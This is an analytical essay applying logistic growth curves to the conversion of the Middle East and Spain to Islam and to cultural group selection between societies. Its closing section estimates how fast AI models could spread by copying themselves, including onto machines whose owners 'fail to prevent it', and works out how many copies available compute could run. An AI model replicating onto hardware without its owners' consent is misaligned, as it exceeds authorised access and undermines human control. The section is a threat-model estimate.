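The Iranian dates come from Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conversion ii. Of Iranians to Islam*, the Iraqi dates from *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, the Syrian dates from Carlson, and the Egyptian dates from the reference article *The Spread of Islam*. The Spanish date is an inference from a finding by Bulliet, as quoted on the website New Age Islam, that the formerly Christian regions converted at "approximately the same rate", allowing for the later conquests of Tunisia and Spain. Iraq took about 250 years to reach the halfway point, and adding 250 years to 711, when the conquest of Spain began, gives about 960.

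The Iraqi figures are consistent with a single logistic curve. An abstract of *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* cites a scholar's estimate, probably Bulliet's, of 16% in 791. That is the share at which Rogers's early majority begins. A rise from 16% to 50% by about 885 implies a growth advantage of 1.8% a year. With the same advantage, Iraq would reach 90% in about 1010, close to the date in the table.

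### A share of the converts

These percentages are shares of the families that eventually converted. A Christian family that never became Muslim has no entry in a dictionary of Muslim scholars, so the calculation excludes it. The curve would therefore end at 100% even in a country where only one family in ten ever converted.

Turning the curve into a share of the population requires another number, the fraction of all families that eventually converted. If this was 80% in Iraq, only 40% of Iraqi families had converted when the curve passed one half in about 885, and converts became a majority in about 915. If it was only 60%, they became a majority in about 975. Counting Arab settlers and their descendants, whom the curve also leaves out, would put a Muslim majority earlier in both cases.

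Many readers have missed this. A world history textbook by Strayer states that about 80% of Persia's population converted between 750 and 900. Even *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, a specialist study, describes the halfway point for Iraq as the date when Muslims began to outnumber everyone else. Lev notes that the historian Alwyn Harrison has defended Bulliet against critics who misread the curve in this way. Nobody can make the correction for Spain because, as Wasserstein says, the size of the total population and the number of people who stayed Christian are both unknown.

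### A rate for Iran

Two dated points are enough to recover the rate of a logistic curve. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Spread of Islam*, a much weaker source than Encyclopaedia Iranica, puts the Muslim share of Iran below 10% at the end of the Umayyad dynasty in 750. If we take 10% in 750 and 80% in 950 as shares of the eventual converts, the log odds rise from −2.20 to 1.39, so

s = (1.39 + 2.20)/200 = 0.018, or 1.8% a year.

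Going from 10% to 90% adds 4.39 to the log odds, which takes about 245 years at 0.018 per year. The halfway point is at about the year 873.

This is the slowest curve that the two statements allow, because their figures are limits: "less than 10%" and "80 percent or more". With 5% in 750, the rate would be 2.2% a year and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 200 years. Strayer's figure implies a still faster rate, 2.9% a year, if a tenth of Iranians had already converted by 750 and another 80% did so by 900.

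Turchin, who fitted curves to Iran and Spain, wrote in reply to a reader that conversion in both took about three centuries to go from small numbers to near saturation. If that means from 2% to 98%, the rate was 2.6% a year. All these rates are below the 3.4% a year that Stark estimated for early Christianity, which began with far fewer people and had no army or treasury to support it until the fourth century.

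We can also express the rate as converts per generation. A growth advantage of 1.8% a year multiplies the odds by 1.84 over a 34-year generation. If Muslims had as many children as their neighbours, every hundred of them had to bring in about 84 converts per generation while Muslims were rare. At 2.9%, they had to bring in about 170.

### Towns before villages

Most of the scholars in the dictionaries lived in towns, while most people in the medieval Middle East farmed. Encyclopaedia Iranica accepts the curve as a description of formal conversion in Iranian towns but warns that the countryside may have been quite different. According to *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, Bulliet concluded in a 2005 chapter that his dates for Iran should be as much as a century later to allow for slower conversion in the villages.

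A delay that long greatly changes the national figures. Suppose that a fifth of Iranians lived in towns and followed the slow curve above, while everyone else followed the same curve a hundred years later. By 950, 80% of the eventual converts in the towns would have converted, but only 40% of those in the villages, or 48% across the whole country.

The combined curve would look almost the same as the original. It would take about 267 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 245 for the towns alone, so no one could have told from its shape that the dates were wrong.

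In Iraq, towns may have held an even smaller fraction of the population. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* cites an estimate of up to half a million townspeople in the early Islamic period. Estimates of Iraq's total population range from about 2.5 million at its peak around 800 to nine or ten million, so townspeople made up at most 5% to 20% of it. Arab soldiers and their families settled mainly in a few new garrison cities, such as Kufa and Basra, so most villagers met few Muslims.

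Conversion also took different courses in northern and southern Iraq. In the south, Muslims acquired large estates early. In the north, many Arab nomads became Muslims quickly, but wealthy Christian landowners remained prominent for longer. A geographer of the time reported that Takrit, on the northern edge of Iraq, still had a Christian majority in the middle of the tenth century, when Bulliet's curve for Iraq had already passed 75%. In the first generations of Muslim rule, the number of Christians in Iraq may even have risen, because some Zoroastrians were becoming Christians.

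The dictionaries also end too early to capture some late converts. Those for Iran stop by 1130, and some of the coverage stops at about 1000. A farmer who converted in 1000 might have had a scholar among his great-grandsons, but that scholar would have lived too late to be included. The last part of Bulliet's curve therefore probably rises too steeply.

Carlson (2018), in *When did the Middle East become Muslim?*, finds that historians over the past century have kept moving the "age of conversions" later, and argues that it should be later still. His reason is again that the surviving books hardly mention farmers. This argument is much better at showing that historians' dates are too early than at showing by how much, because the same lack of evidence prevents anyone from measuring how slowly the farmers converted.

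### The Spanish genealogies

Spain has weaker data than Iran, the only other region with a published sample size. About 7,000 Spanish biographies yielded 154 genealogies, or 2.2%, compared with 7.8% for Iran. The historian Mayte Penelas considered 154 cases too few to support Bulliet's conclusions.

The percentage matters less than she suggests, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of cases. With 154 cases, the 95% margin of error at the halfway point is about eight percentage points either way. On a curve as slow as the Iranian one, an error of that size moves the date by about 18 years. The greater worry is that the sample is not random, since it includes only families that still remembered a non-Muslim ancestor. Families that had forgotten or concealed one may have converted at a different time.

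Penelas proposed two further signs of conversion. One is a father recorded as ʿAbd Allah, "servant of God", because an eleventh-century handbook advised notaries to use that name for a convert's father if his real name was unknown or sounded ugly in Arabic. The other is the surname al-Islami, which a convert might have.

Wasserstein tested the proposal on a list of 1,631 learned men who lived in Muslim Spain between 711 and 961. Forty had ʿAbd Allah as their earliest named ancestor. Most of the forty had a surname linking them to an Arab tribe, the Berbers of North Africa or a place outside Spain. At most four or five could have been converts, and Wasserstein was certain of none. Penelas had found only one man with the surname al-Islami, and Wasserstein thinks that man is probably fictitious.

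Wasserstein concludes that it may be impossible to identify Spanish converts in a way that permits statistical analysis. His test shows that historians cannot use these two signs to enlarge the sample, but it does not undermine the sign Bulliet used, a recognisably foreign name further back in the family.

But that sign also has problems. A scholar who died in 998 traced his line through five ancestors with names common among Muslims to a man called al-Balakayush, and then to ʿUlyan "the Goth". Wasserstein thinks any of the four earliest men in this line could have been the convert, a span of three generations, or about a century by Bulliet's reckoning. The method also works only if converts behaved consistently, either keeping their old names and giving their sons Muslim ones or changing their own names on conversion. No source records that converts in Spain changed their names.

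Wasserstein still finds Bulliet's general account plausible, partly because the results for different regions resemble each other. This resemblance is weaker support than it seems, because running totals always rise from zero to 100%, and dictionaries from the same centuries will tend to yield conversion dates in the same centuries.

### Names that Christians and Muslims shared

Names are also an uncertain guide to religion in Egypt and Palestine. Two men buried in the Muslim cemetery at Aswan were called Bilal ibn Andriya and Ishaq ibn Ibrahim. Bilal could be a Christian or a Muslim name, and Ishaq and Ibrahim are the Arabic forms of Isaac and Abraham. Lev also describes a study of papyri from the Fayyum, an oasis south-west of Cairo, dating to the second half of the eleventh century. In these papyri, 26% of the names were clearly Muslim and 38% could have been Christian or Muslim. If the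 names represent the local population, the Muslim share was between 26% and 64%.

In Palestine, many Christians of the Melkite church, the largest in the region, took Arabic names without changing their religion. By 980 they were reading the scriptures in Arabic instead of Aramaic. If such a family later converted to Islam, a historian who dated the conversion by the first Arabic name in its genealogy might place it a generation or two too early. The Melkites, the Jews and the Samaritans also had separate histories, so Lev argues that historians should study each community on its own.

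The best independent check on the method comes from Egypt's conversion from paganism to Christianity. Roger Bagnall, citing Bulliet, used names in Egyptian documents to trace this change and concluded that 90% of Egyptians were Christian by the end of the fourth century. A later study, also using names, dated overwhelming Christianisation to about the middle of the fifth century, some fifty years later.

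Turchin (2011), in *Toward Cliodynamics*, fitted a logistic curve to Bagnall's figures. He later found a list of pagan and Christian office-holders in the Roman Empire between 324 and 455, and compared the curve with it. The curve explained 57% of the variation in the proportion of office-holders who were Christian. This is fairly good evidence that names can track a religious change, at least among the kind of people who held office.

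Bulliet addressed his critics in a later chapter, "The Conversion Curve Revisited". Lev grants that Bulliet's recent work shows how widely historians can apply the study of names, but thinks how to interpret the findings for Islam remains an open question. Harrison also found that the curves for Egypt and Palestine disagree completely with the written evidence on conversion.

Estimates for the mass conversion of the Copts, Egypt's native Christians, differ by five centuries. Tamer el-Leithy, whose work O'Sullivan (2006) discusses, holds that they converted en masse only in the fourteenth century. He denies that there was any wave of conversion in the ninth and attributes that idea to a misreading of the medieval historian al-Maqrizi. His date and Bulliet's could both be right if the scholars in the dictionaries came from the minority of families that had converted early.

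### People who converted back

A running total can only go up, because it counts each family once, when it enters. In the share equation's terms, Bulliet estimated recruitment but not departures.

Many people in Syria left Islam. A tenth-century geographer who praised the region admitted that some of its people had done so. Carlson cites a village between Aleppo and Antioch that had a mosque in the eleventh century but was entirely Christian by the early thirteenth. The Byzantines and then the Crusaders ruled parts of Syria between 969 and 1291. Under the Crusaders, enough Muslims wanted to become Christians that the church had to write new rules on their marriages and on slaves who converted.

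Bulliet found it hard to relate his Syrian curve to the region's political or religious history, writing that Syria "does not present a tidy, easily understandable picture". He suggested that Christians in the mountains converted late and that their conversion gave rise to groups such as the Druze.

In Central Asia the reversals came earlier. Qutayba ibn Muslim, who conquered the lands beyond the Oxus river between about 706 and 712, made the inhabitants share their homes with Arabs and paid two dirhams to anyone who came to Friday prayers. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, many converts returned to their old religion as soon as his army left. A count of converts in those years would have greatly overstated the lasting growth of Islam.

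### Contact with Muslims

If people converted through contact with Muslims, we would expect conversions to follow a logistic curve. Turchin compared this explanation with two others, using conversion data for Iran and Spain. In one, people convert without contact, so the curve is steepest at the start. In the other, conversion speeds up only once there are enough converts. The contact model fitted the data much better than either.

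The test is strong evidence against the idea that most people converted soon after the conquest, but it cannot rule out sudden waves of conversion later. If the true gap between generations varied by ten years around the average, a date four generations back would typically be wrong by about 20 years, and one date in twenty by more than 40. A wave of conversion that lasted ten years would look like a gentle rise over most of a century. The same errors would make a short interruption hard to detect, which limits how well genealogies can support Turchin's argument that wars and imperial collapses did not disrupt the growth of world religions.

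Other evidence suggests that contact mattered. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, everyday contact probably won converts in Khorasan, in north-eastern Iran, where many Arab settlers lived close to Persians. The movement that brought the Abbasid dynasty to power in 750 recruited there by sending preachers into the towns, holding debates and serving free meals. The rapid rise in conversions after 750 may therefore be partly due to organised missions, as well as to people meeting more Muslims.

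### Taxes and status

Muslim governments charged non-Muslims a poll tax, the *jizya*, and the simplest economic explanation for conversion is that people wanted to avoid it. The whole town of Qazvin supposedly converted for this reason. The caliph ʿUmar II, who ruled from 717 to 720, promised converts relief from the tax, and many people accepted the offer.

Encyclopaedia Iranica nevertheless calls this explanation controversial when applied to ordinary people. Converts owed the alms tax instead, and some officials kept collecting the old taxes from them or invented new ones. In 728 the governor Ashras ibn ʿAbd Allah seems to have insisted that new Muslims around Samarkand be circumcised, perform the rituals and read from the Quran before he recognised their conversion. Lev sees a similar concern in the letters of ʿUmar II, who wanted a policy that was ethical by Islamic standards but still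 demanded a lot of converts.

The timing is also evidence against the tax as the main cause. A fixed financial reward should have attracted the poorest or least devout people first and produced many conversions in the early decades, when the curves for Iran and Iraq were nearly flat. This objection is weaker if converts could not rely on the exemption until later, because the reward would then have grown over time and could have produced an S-shaped curve without much personal influence.

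Some of the Iranian landed gentry had a clearer motive for converting. They wanted to keep their rank and escape the humiliation of a tax from which their class had been exempt before the conquest. Court officials also converted out of ambition. In Egypt in the 960s, a Jewish official called Yaʿqub ibn Killis converted at the ruler's residence, walked home at the head of a large crowd, and became vizier, the head of the government.

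These social rewards changed as Islam spread. An early convert had to attach himself to an Arab patron and might lose his old friends and relatives. Once most of a person's neighbours were Muslims, remaining non-Muslim became a disadvantage. Muslim law made it hard for non-Muslims to inherit from Muslim relatives, and the eleventh-century statesman Nizam al-Mulk opposed employing them in public service or even attending their funerals. *Conversion to Islam* (2011) argues that the first convert in a community and the last almost certainly have different motives. There is no strong reason to expect a constant growth advantage over three hundred years, so the 1.8% to 2.9% calculated for Iran is better understood as an average.

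### Settlers, wives and children

Part of the growth in the Muslim share came from migration rather than conversion. Arab settlers arrived as Muslims, and some non-Muslims left, including Zoroastrians who fled Iran. Settlement could change a town quickly, as at Qom in western Iran, where a colony of Arabs led by two brothers turned the area into a stronghold of Shiism, one of the two main branches of Islam.

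Marriage added to the difference. Islamic law allows a Muslim man to marry a Christian or Jewish woman but forbids a Muslim woman to marry a non-Muslim man, and it treats the children of a Muslim father as Muslims. Suppose all Muslim women had Muslim husbands and one Muslim man in ten also had a Christian wife. If all the wives had equally large families, 10% more Muslim children would be born in each generation, without any conversions. Over a 34-year generation, that adds about 0.3% a year to Muslim growth, a sixth of the slowest rate calculated for Iran.

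Bulliet's genealogies cannot show this growth because they list only fathers. A Muslim scholar with a Christian mother and paternal grandmother looks the same in the dictionary as one whose family had been entirely Muslim for generations. The curve dates conversions in the male line, and the Muslim share of the population could have risen faster than those conversions alone would imply.

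## Estimating how fast customs replace one another between societies

Islam spread through conquest and settlement as well as individual conversion. Other customs can also spread when a society expands at its neighbours' expense or its neighbours imitate it. Charles Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. Researchers now call the cultural version of this idea cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that have them survive, conquer, attract migrants or are imitated more often than other groups.

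We can project such changes by counting groups instead of people and letting p be the share of groups that have a custom. The growth advantage then depends on how often groups break up, take in outsiders or change their customs.

### Four routes between societies

| Route | Does it require deaths? | Does it require extra births? | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest and resettlement | Yes, unless the losers flee | Yes, to fill the land | Wars and population growth |
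| Break-up, with survivors absorbed | No, though the fighting usually kills some | No | How often groups lose wars |
| Migration to better-off groups | No | No | How many people move and how quickly they adapt |
| Imitation of successful neighbours | No | No | How often people copy outsiders |

Ancient DNA can sometimes show whether a custom spread because its people replaced others or because others adopted it. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, review several cases from the spread of farming. In Malawi, farmers of West African origin almost completely replaced the earlier inhabitants. In Latvia, a farming way of life seems to have spread without many people moving. Those who took it up show no trace of ancestry from Anatolia, the source of much of the ancestry of central Europe's first farmers.

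For recent changes, it helps to ask whether outsiders can see the custom. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of "gangs" of lobster fishers who defend their own waters. Neighbouring gangs can see a radio antenna on a boat and copy the idea. They cannot see a good bookkeeping system, but it could still spread if gangs without one tend to fail.

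### Clan extinctions in New Guinea

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly groups disappear. It uses ethnographers' accounts of New Guinea peoples, among whom war between clans was common. One of its strongest cases was the Mae Enga. The anthropologist Mervin Meggitt, who had studied them, estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war.

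Turchin describes a typical clan extinction in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. The clan loses a war with a neighbour, and most of its members survive but scatter and join other clans where they have relatives.

By this measure, 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation. For the New Guinea groups, Turchin gives a range of 1.6% to 31.3% and a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace cite the same study for a rate of 10%.

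Writers usually quote the result as a minimum of 500 to 1,000 years for a custom to spread from group to group. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that groups with the custom never die out, that a fraction ε of the other groups dies out each generation, and that the surviving groups divide to fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a group has the custom are then multiplied by 1/(1 − ε) each generation.

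For the Mae Enga, ε is 0.18, so the odds rise by a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22. Going from 10% of groups to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes ln(81)/ln(1.22), or about 22 generations. At 25 years each, that is roughly 550 years. The other rates give very different answers:

| Groups lost per generation | Growth advantage per year | Years from 10% to 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 0.06% | 6,800 |
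| 10% (Zhang and Mace) | 0.4% | 1,040 |
| 16.7% (median) | 0.7% | 600 |
| 18% (Mae Enga) | 0.8% | 550 |
| 31.3% (highest) | 1.5% | 290 |

Even the highest rate is below the 1.8% a year that was the slowest estimate for conversion to Islam in Iran.

These are minimum times because they assume the custom gives complete protection. If it only halved the risk, from 18% to 9% per generation, the Mae Enga figure would rise from 550 years to about 1,050. The times also exclude how long the first groups took to acquire the custom.

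Boyd, Richerson and Henrich simulated the process in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011), using 50 groups of 1,000 people. At the start, only one group had a beneficial custom. Each group without it had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and settlers from a single surviving group replaced each group that died out. The custom spread during the 500 simulated years. By the share equation, it should reach half the groups after about 260 years.

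The paper describes its extinction rates as roughly consistent with the New Guinea data, but the simulated groups at first die out as fast as in the most extreme New Guinea case. Almost every group lacks the custom at the start, and groups without it die out at 1.5% a year, or 31% over 25 years. The average rate falls to the New Guinea median only when about half the groups have the custom.

Turchin's more basic objection is that the study counts the wrong kind of group. Clans belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups, and dialect groups to language groups. A custom that every Enga clan shares does not spread when one Enga clan destroys another. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that whole language groups rarely die out. He thinks mountains and forests keep wars small there, while on the open Eurasian steppe a single people could spread its language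 over thousands of kilometres.

The number of languages is indirect evidence, because new languages may form as fast as old ones disappear. Even so, his objection limits the 500-year figure to customs that differ from clan to clan, such as how a clan chooses its war leaders, if clans do differ in this. For customs that differ only between language groups, the minimum must be much longer. One of Turchin's readers adds that the Enga are reputed to be among the country's more quarrelsome peoples, so their rate may also be unusually high.

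### The Nuer and the Dinka

Conquest can be much faster when the winners absorb the people they defeat. The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, roughly quadrupled their territory between about 1820 and 1890, mainly by expanding onto the land of the neighbouring Dinka. Their territory grew by about 2% a year, more than twice the growth advantage in the Mae Enga calculation.

Zhang and Mace name the Nuer and the Mongols as militarily successful peoples who often assimilated those they defeated. Absorbing the defeated removes one limit on conquest, because the winners do not have to wait for their own children to fill the land. Captured women also raise children in the winners' society. Among the Comanche of North America, captives and their descendants became Comanche within one or two generations.

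The 2% rate is for land, and the number of people living as Nuer may have grown more slowly or more quickly. It is also a poor guide to the typical pace of conquest, since the Nuer are well known because they expanded so much. A fair average would include all the peoples who attacked their neighbours and gained nothing.

### Copying successful neighbours

In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson proposed a way for customs to spread between groups without war. They assumed that individuals do better by following whichever of two customs is common in their own group, as when people punish anyone who breaks the local rule. They also assumed that one of the customs makes the whole group better off. A group can therefore keep the worse custom, because the first few people to change would be worse off.

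Boyd and colleagues give a version of the model that we can use to work out when a neighbour's example is enough. Let x be the share of a group that follows the better custom. Each person's payoff is

without the custom: 1 + gx

with the custom: 1 + a(x − c) + gx.

Everybody receives the benefit g, whether or not they follow the custom. Followers do better than other members of their group only when x is above the tipping point c. The parameter a measures how much the local majority matters. In each round, each person compares themselves with one other person and copies that person with probability ½(1 + d), where d is the other person's payoff minus their own.

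This example uses c = 0.5 and a = 0.2, with 2% of comparisons made with outsiders, as in the extinction simulation. All those outsiders live in a neighbouring group where everyone follows the better custom. Local copying pulls people back towards the old custom, and this pull is strongest, relative to the number of people still to convert, when about a quarter of the group has changed. At that point, the number of followers lost to local copying each round equals 1.2% of the non-followers. If g is zero, the neighbours convert 1.1% of the non-followers each round, and the change stalls. If g is 0.5, they convert nearly 1.5%, and the better custom spreads through the group. The smallest benefit g that allows this is about 0.17.

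With g at 0.5, half the group has adopted the custom after about 145 rounds. If people compare themselves with others once a year, that takes about 145 years for a single group, which is slow. If they do so every month, it takes about 12 years. Imitation can be much faster than extinction because people can reconsider what they do many times between wars.

Whether a custom spreads also depends on which groups people meet. In the example, all the outsiders came from one successful group. If people instead met outsiders from 500 groups at random, only about one outsider in 500 would come from that group, and no other group would tip. Boyd and colleagues found that a beneficial custom then stays common where it began but can't spread. If groups have contact only with their neighbours, each group that changes can tip the next, but crossing many groups still takes time because each has to tip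 in turn.

Societies in contact do not always copy each other's customs quickly. According to Zhang and Mace, foragers and farmers in Neolithic Scandinavia lived in the same region for up to 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, with little or no sign that the two groups mixed. The foragers may have seen no advantage in farming, or the advantage may have been hard to gain without changing many other customs at once.

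Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this process is group selection, because the custom can take over a new group only if it benefits individuals there. Individual advantage does complete the change past the tipping point, but the original group's success attracts the first imitators, and without them the neighbours would never reach that point. The name doesn't affect a projection, but the need for a visible benefit does, because neighbours are unlikely to copy a custom whose benefits appear only after decades.

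All these models start with at least one group that already has the custom. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways a group could first acquire it, including chance and shared experience. They think defeat in the Second World War moved Japan from militarism towards pacifism, and that Japan could have drawn the opposite lesson if a few battles had gone differently. Nobody can forecast when such an event will happen, so a projection should start when the first group adopts the custom.

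### Moving to better-off groups

In a 2009 model by Boyd and Richerson, people are more likely to leave a group that is doing badly for one that is doing well, and they take up the customs of their new neighbours. The successful group grows and its customs become more common, even if everyone has the same number of children.

Suppose a tenth of a region's people live in a successful society. Each year, 2% of the others move in and 1% of its own members move out, and everyone who moves adopts the customs of their new society at once. In the share equation, these are the rates of joining and leaving without contact, j = 0.02 and e = 0.01. The successful society reaches half the region's population in about 41 years and eventually levels off at two-thirds. At the Mae Enga rate of group extinction, a custom would take about 280 years to spread from a tenth of groups to half.

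The weak point is the assumption that newcomers adapt. At the start of the example, 1.8% of the region's people move each year into a society that has only 10% of them, so each year's newcomers equal 18% of its population. If arrivals continued at that rate and took more than about five and a half years on average to adopt the local custom, most of the society would soon be people who had not yet adopted it. A small society can therefore lose its custom because it attracts so many people, which gives successful groups a reason to limit immigration.

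*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* simulates the extreme case, in which newcomers never adapt. In the simulation, people who don't cooperate move into the one cooperative group to share its benefits, and cooperation there disappears. It declines fastest at first, when the group is most attractive. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* also concludes that migration without acculturation breaks down the differences between groups. To project the effect of migration, a forecaster needs to know how long migrants take to adapt as well as how many arrive.

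### What keeps groups different

All four routes require groups to differ. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain why biologists doubt that groups often differ enough genetically. Migration mixes the groups' genes unless very few people move between them, and selfish individuals do better than helpful ones inside every group. Cultural differences can survive migration if newcomers change their behaviour, for instance because they copy the majority or because people punish rule-breakers.

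Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, tested whether culture makes helping more likely to spread. In their models, a helper gives something up and the other members of the group share a benefit. Culture can favour helping more strongly than genes do when helping affects how many children people have and people also learn from others in their group, but less strongly than genes do when helping affects only whom people imitate.

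Imitation adds copies without removing the original. When a helpful group raises more children, those who move away leave room at home for others. When outsiders imitate a member of the group, that member stays and still competes with the rest of the group for imitators, so helping groupmates strengthens one's rivals. Lehmann and colleagues find that imitation can even favour behaviour that harms other members of the group.

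Boyd and colleagues accept this reasoning but deny that it applies to their own models. In the main model by Lehmann and colleagues, a helper always does worse than the rest of the group, so imitation does not sustain helping in any group for long. In the neighbour-imitation model, each custom benefits its followers once it is common. Unlike Boyd and colleagues, Lehmann and colleagues also assume that learning that favours better results changes groups much more slowly than contact between groups mixes them.

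If learning is that slow, groups differ mainly because their members happen to have copied the same people. The resemblance within groups, on a scale from zero to one, is then approximately

R = 1/[nm(2 − m)],

where n is the size of a group and m is the fraction of comparisons with outsiders. With 100 people and m = 0.02, R is about 0.25. With 1,000 people it is only 0.025, so large groups would hardly differ. In the simulations by Boyd and colleagues, fast learning keeps R at about 0.8 whatever the size of the group, because each group settles on one custom or the other and pulls stray members back.

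Lehmann and colleagues suggest that large groups could still differ if many people learned from one prestigious teacher. If each person learns from the teacher with probability t, R is at least t², so half the group would have to learn from the teacher for R to reach 0.25. Boyd and colleagues compare this with a survey in a Fijian village of 210 people, in which researchers asked people whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. The chance that two villagers would learn from the same person was only 3% to 5%.

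This is fair evidence against a single dominant teacher, though it comes from one village and concerns practical skills, which people may learn differently from moral rules. The border between Romance and Germanic languages is better evidence for fast learning. It still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although huge numbers of people have crossed it. But a migrant who doesn't speak the local language has an immediate reason to learn it, and the pressure to adopt local habits of generosity may be much weaker. Boyd and colleagues accept that the slow-learning models may fit differences between villages or bands within one people.

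The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If learning is slow, a custom's share rises gradually and at about the same pace in every group. If learning is fast, most groups show no change for a long time and then change quickly, so an average across groups wouldn't show how close any one of them is to changing.

### Measuring cultural differences

Researchers usually measure these differences with a statistic from genetics, F_ST, the fraction of all variation that lies between groups. For a custom that people either follow or do not,

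F_ST = (variance of x across groups) / [x̄(1 − x̄)],

where x̄ is the average share. If 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large one follow the custom, F_ST is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. At 95% and 5%, it is 0.81.

Boyd and colleagues cite a 2009 study of neighbouring countries by Adrian Bell and two co-authors. Even its lowest estimate of the cultural differences between neighbours was more than ten times the genetic differences. Four large East African peoples also differed considerably in culture after the team allowed for their different environments.

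These measurements became part of a wider dispute in 2016, when Richerson and many co-authors set out the evidence for cultural group selection and other researchers published replies. Agustín Fuentes and Marc Kissel objected that the article misapplied F_ST. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson argued that a high F_ST does not prove that distinct groups exist, because customs may change gradually with distance.

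In ten villages along a coast, the share of people who follow a custom might rise by ten percentage points from each village to the next, from 5% in the first to 95% in the last. If we call the first five villages one people and the last five another, their averages are 25% and 75%, and F_ST is 0.25. Yet the two villages on either side of the dividing line differ by only ten points, the same as any other neighbours. This is a serious objection to using averages for whole countries. The remedy is to sample people close to both sides of a border and look for a sudden jump.

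In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew tested a prediction of the theory instead. They recorded the moral beliefs of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, and asked how willing they were to cooperate with members of other groups. People were more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture was similar to their own. The theory predicts this if competition between culturally different groups shaped the rules about whom to help. But groups that have long cooperated may also have grown alike through contact, and a single survey cannot establish whether the similarity or the cooperation came first.

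### Rival explanations

Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham think instead that self-interested people make the rules that support cooperation, partly by bargaining and partly by coercion. If so, a custom could change within a few years without any competition between societies. A forecaster who knew only that the custom had spread might then wrongly credit the success of the groups that had it. Rules that spread through competition should help the group as a whole, while rules that powerful people impose may mainly help the powerful.

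Carlos Santana and colleagues also object that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's customs, as when people combine a new religion with parts of an old one, and that cultural group selection might not explain which ones they choose. Boyd and Richerson count such mixing as an advantage of imitation, because a society can combine good customs that began in different places. Projections therefore need a separate rate for each custom. The share of societies that call themselves Christian, for example, may rise much faster than the share that give up ancestor worship.

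*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) takes up a more general criticism by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that people usually learn from several others and from their surroundings, so a custom has no single "parent" and no clear line of descent. This makes it hard to count one person's cultural offspring. This problem matters less for whole groups, since a village can keep the same marriage rule for centuries even if no villager can say who taught it to them.

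In *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, a reply to their critics, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues say that their main aim had been to sketch the empirical case for cultural group selection. They stress that cultural variation between groups is massive in humans and modest or absent in other species. This variation shows that selection between groups could happen, but not how much of any particular change it caused. Turchin and Thomas Currie, who are sympathetic to the theory, think historical and archaeological data could test it against its rivals. Such a test would need data on when each society adopted a custom, what its neighbours were doing at the time, and whether its people survived the change.

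Present-day languages provide part of such a record. About 6,000 are still spoken, and Zhang and Mace cite a prediction that 90% will be extinct or moribund by the end of the century. If the same share were lost each year, about half the remaining languages would reach that state every 25 years, a faster rate than for any of the New Guinea clans. A language can disappear without anyone dying early, if parents stop passing it on to their children.

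## Estimating how fast AI systems could spread by copying themselves

An AI model is a set of files that a computer can copy exactly in minutes, whereas people take years to learn a language. If every copy could start another, their number could double many times a day, far faster than any religion or custom has grown. But a model does nothing until a machine runs it, so the number of running copies depends on how many machines are available and how much computing power each copy needs.

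### What a running copy needs

Most of a model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as its example. Kimi has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at half a byte each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about seven minutes (500 × 8 / 10 = 400 seconds).

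Running the model takes much more equipment. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory for each token. Operators run many conversations at once so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Each conversation still needs its own processing and its own memory for the text so far, about 0.28 GB for 8,000 tokens.

It therefore makes more sense to count running sessions than sets of weights. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an AI agent as one continuously running session of a model, and "copy" has the same meaning here. The limit is then

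copies = accessible compute ÷ compute per copy.

Compute means processors and the memory and electricity they need. Whichever runs out first limits how many copies can run. Compute is accessible only if the machines are free and their owner either allows copies to run on them or fails to prevent it.

### A worked example

Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi can generate about 400,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, one rack supports about 11,400 copies (400,000 / 35). Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of these chips by the end of 2025, some of them faster than the ones in this example.

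| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all racks | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The number of copies that can run varies by a factor of 40 depending on how much text each one reads. Coding agents are near the low end of that range because they often work through long files. An estimate of how many AIs the world could run means little unless it specifies the model and the kind of work.

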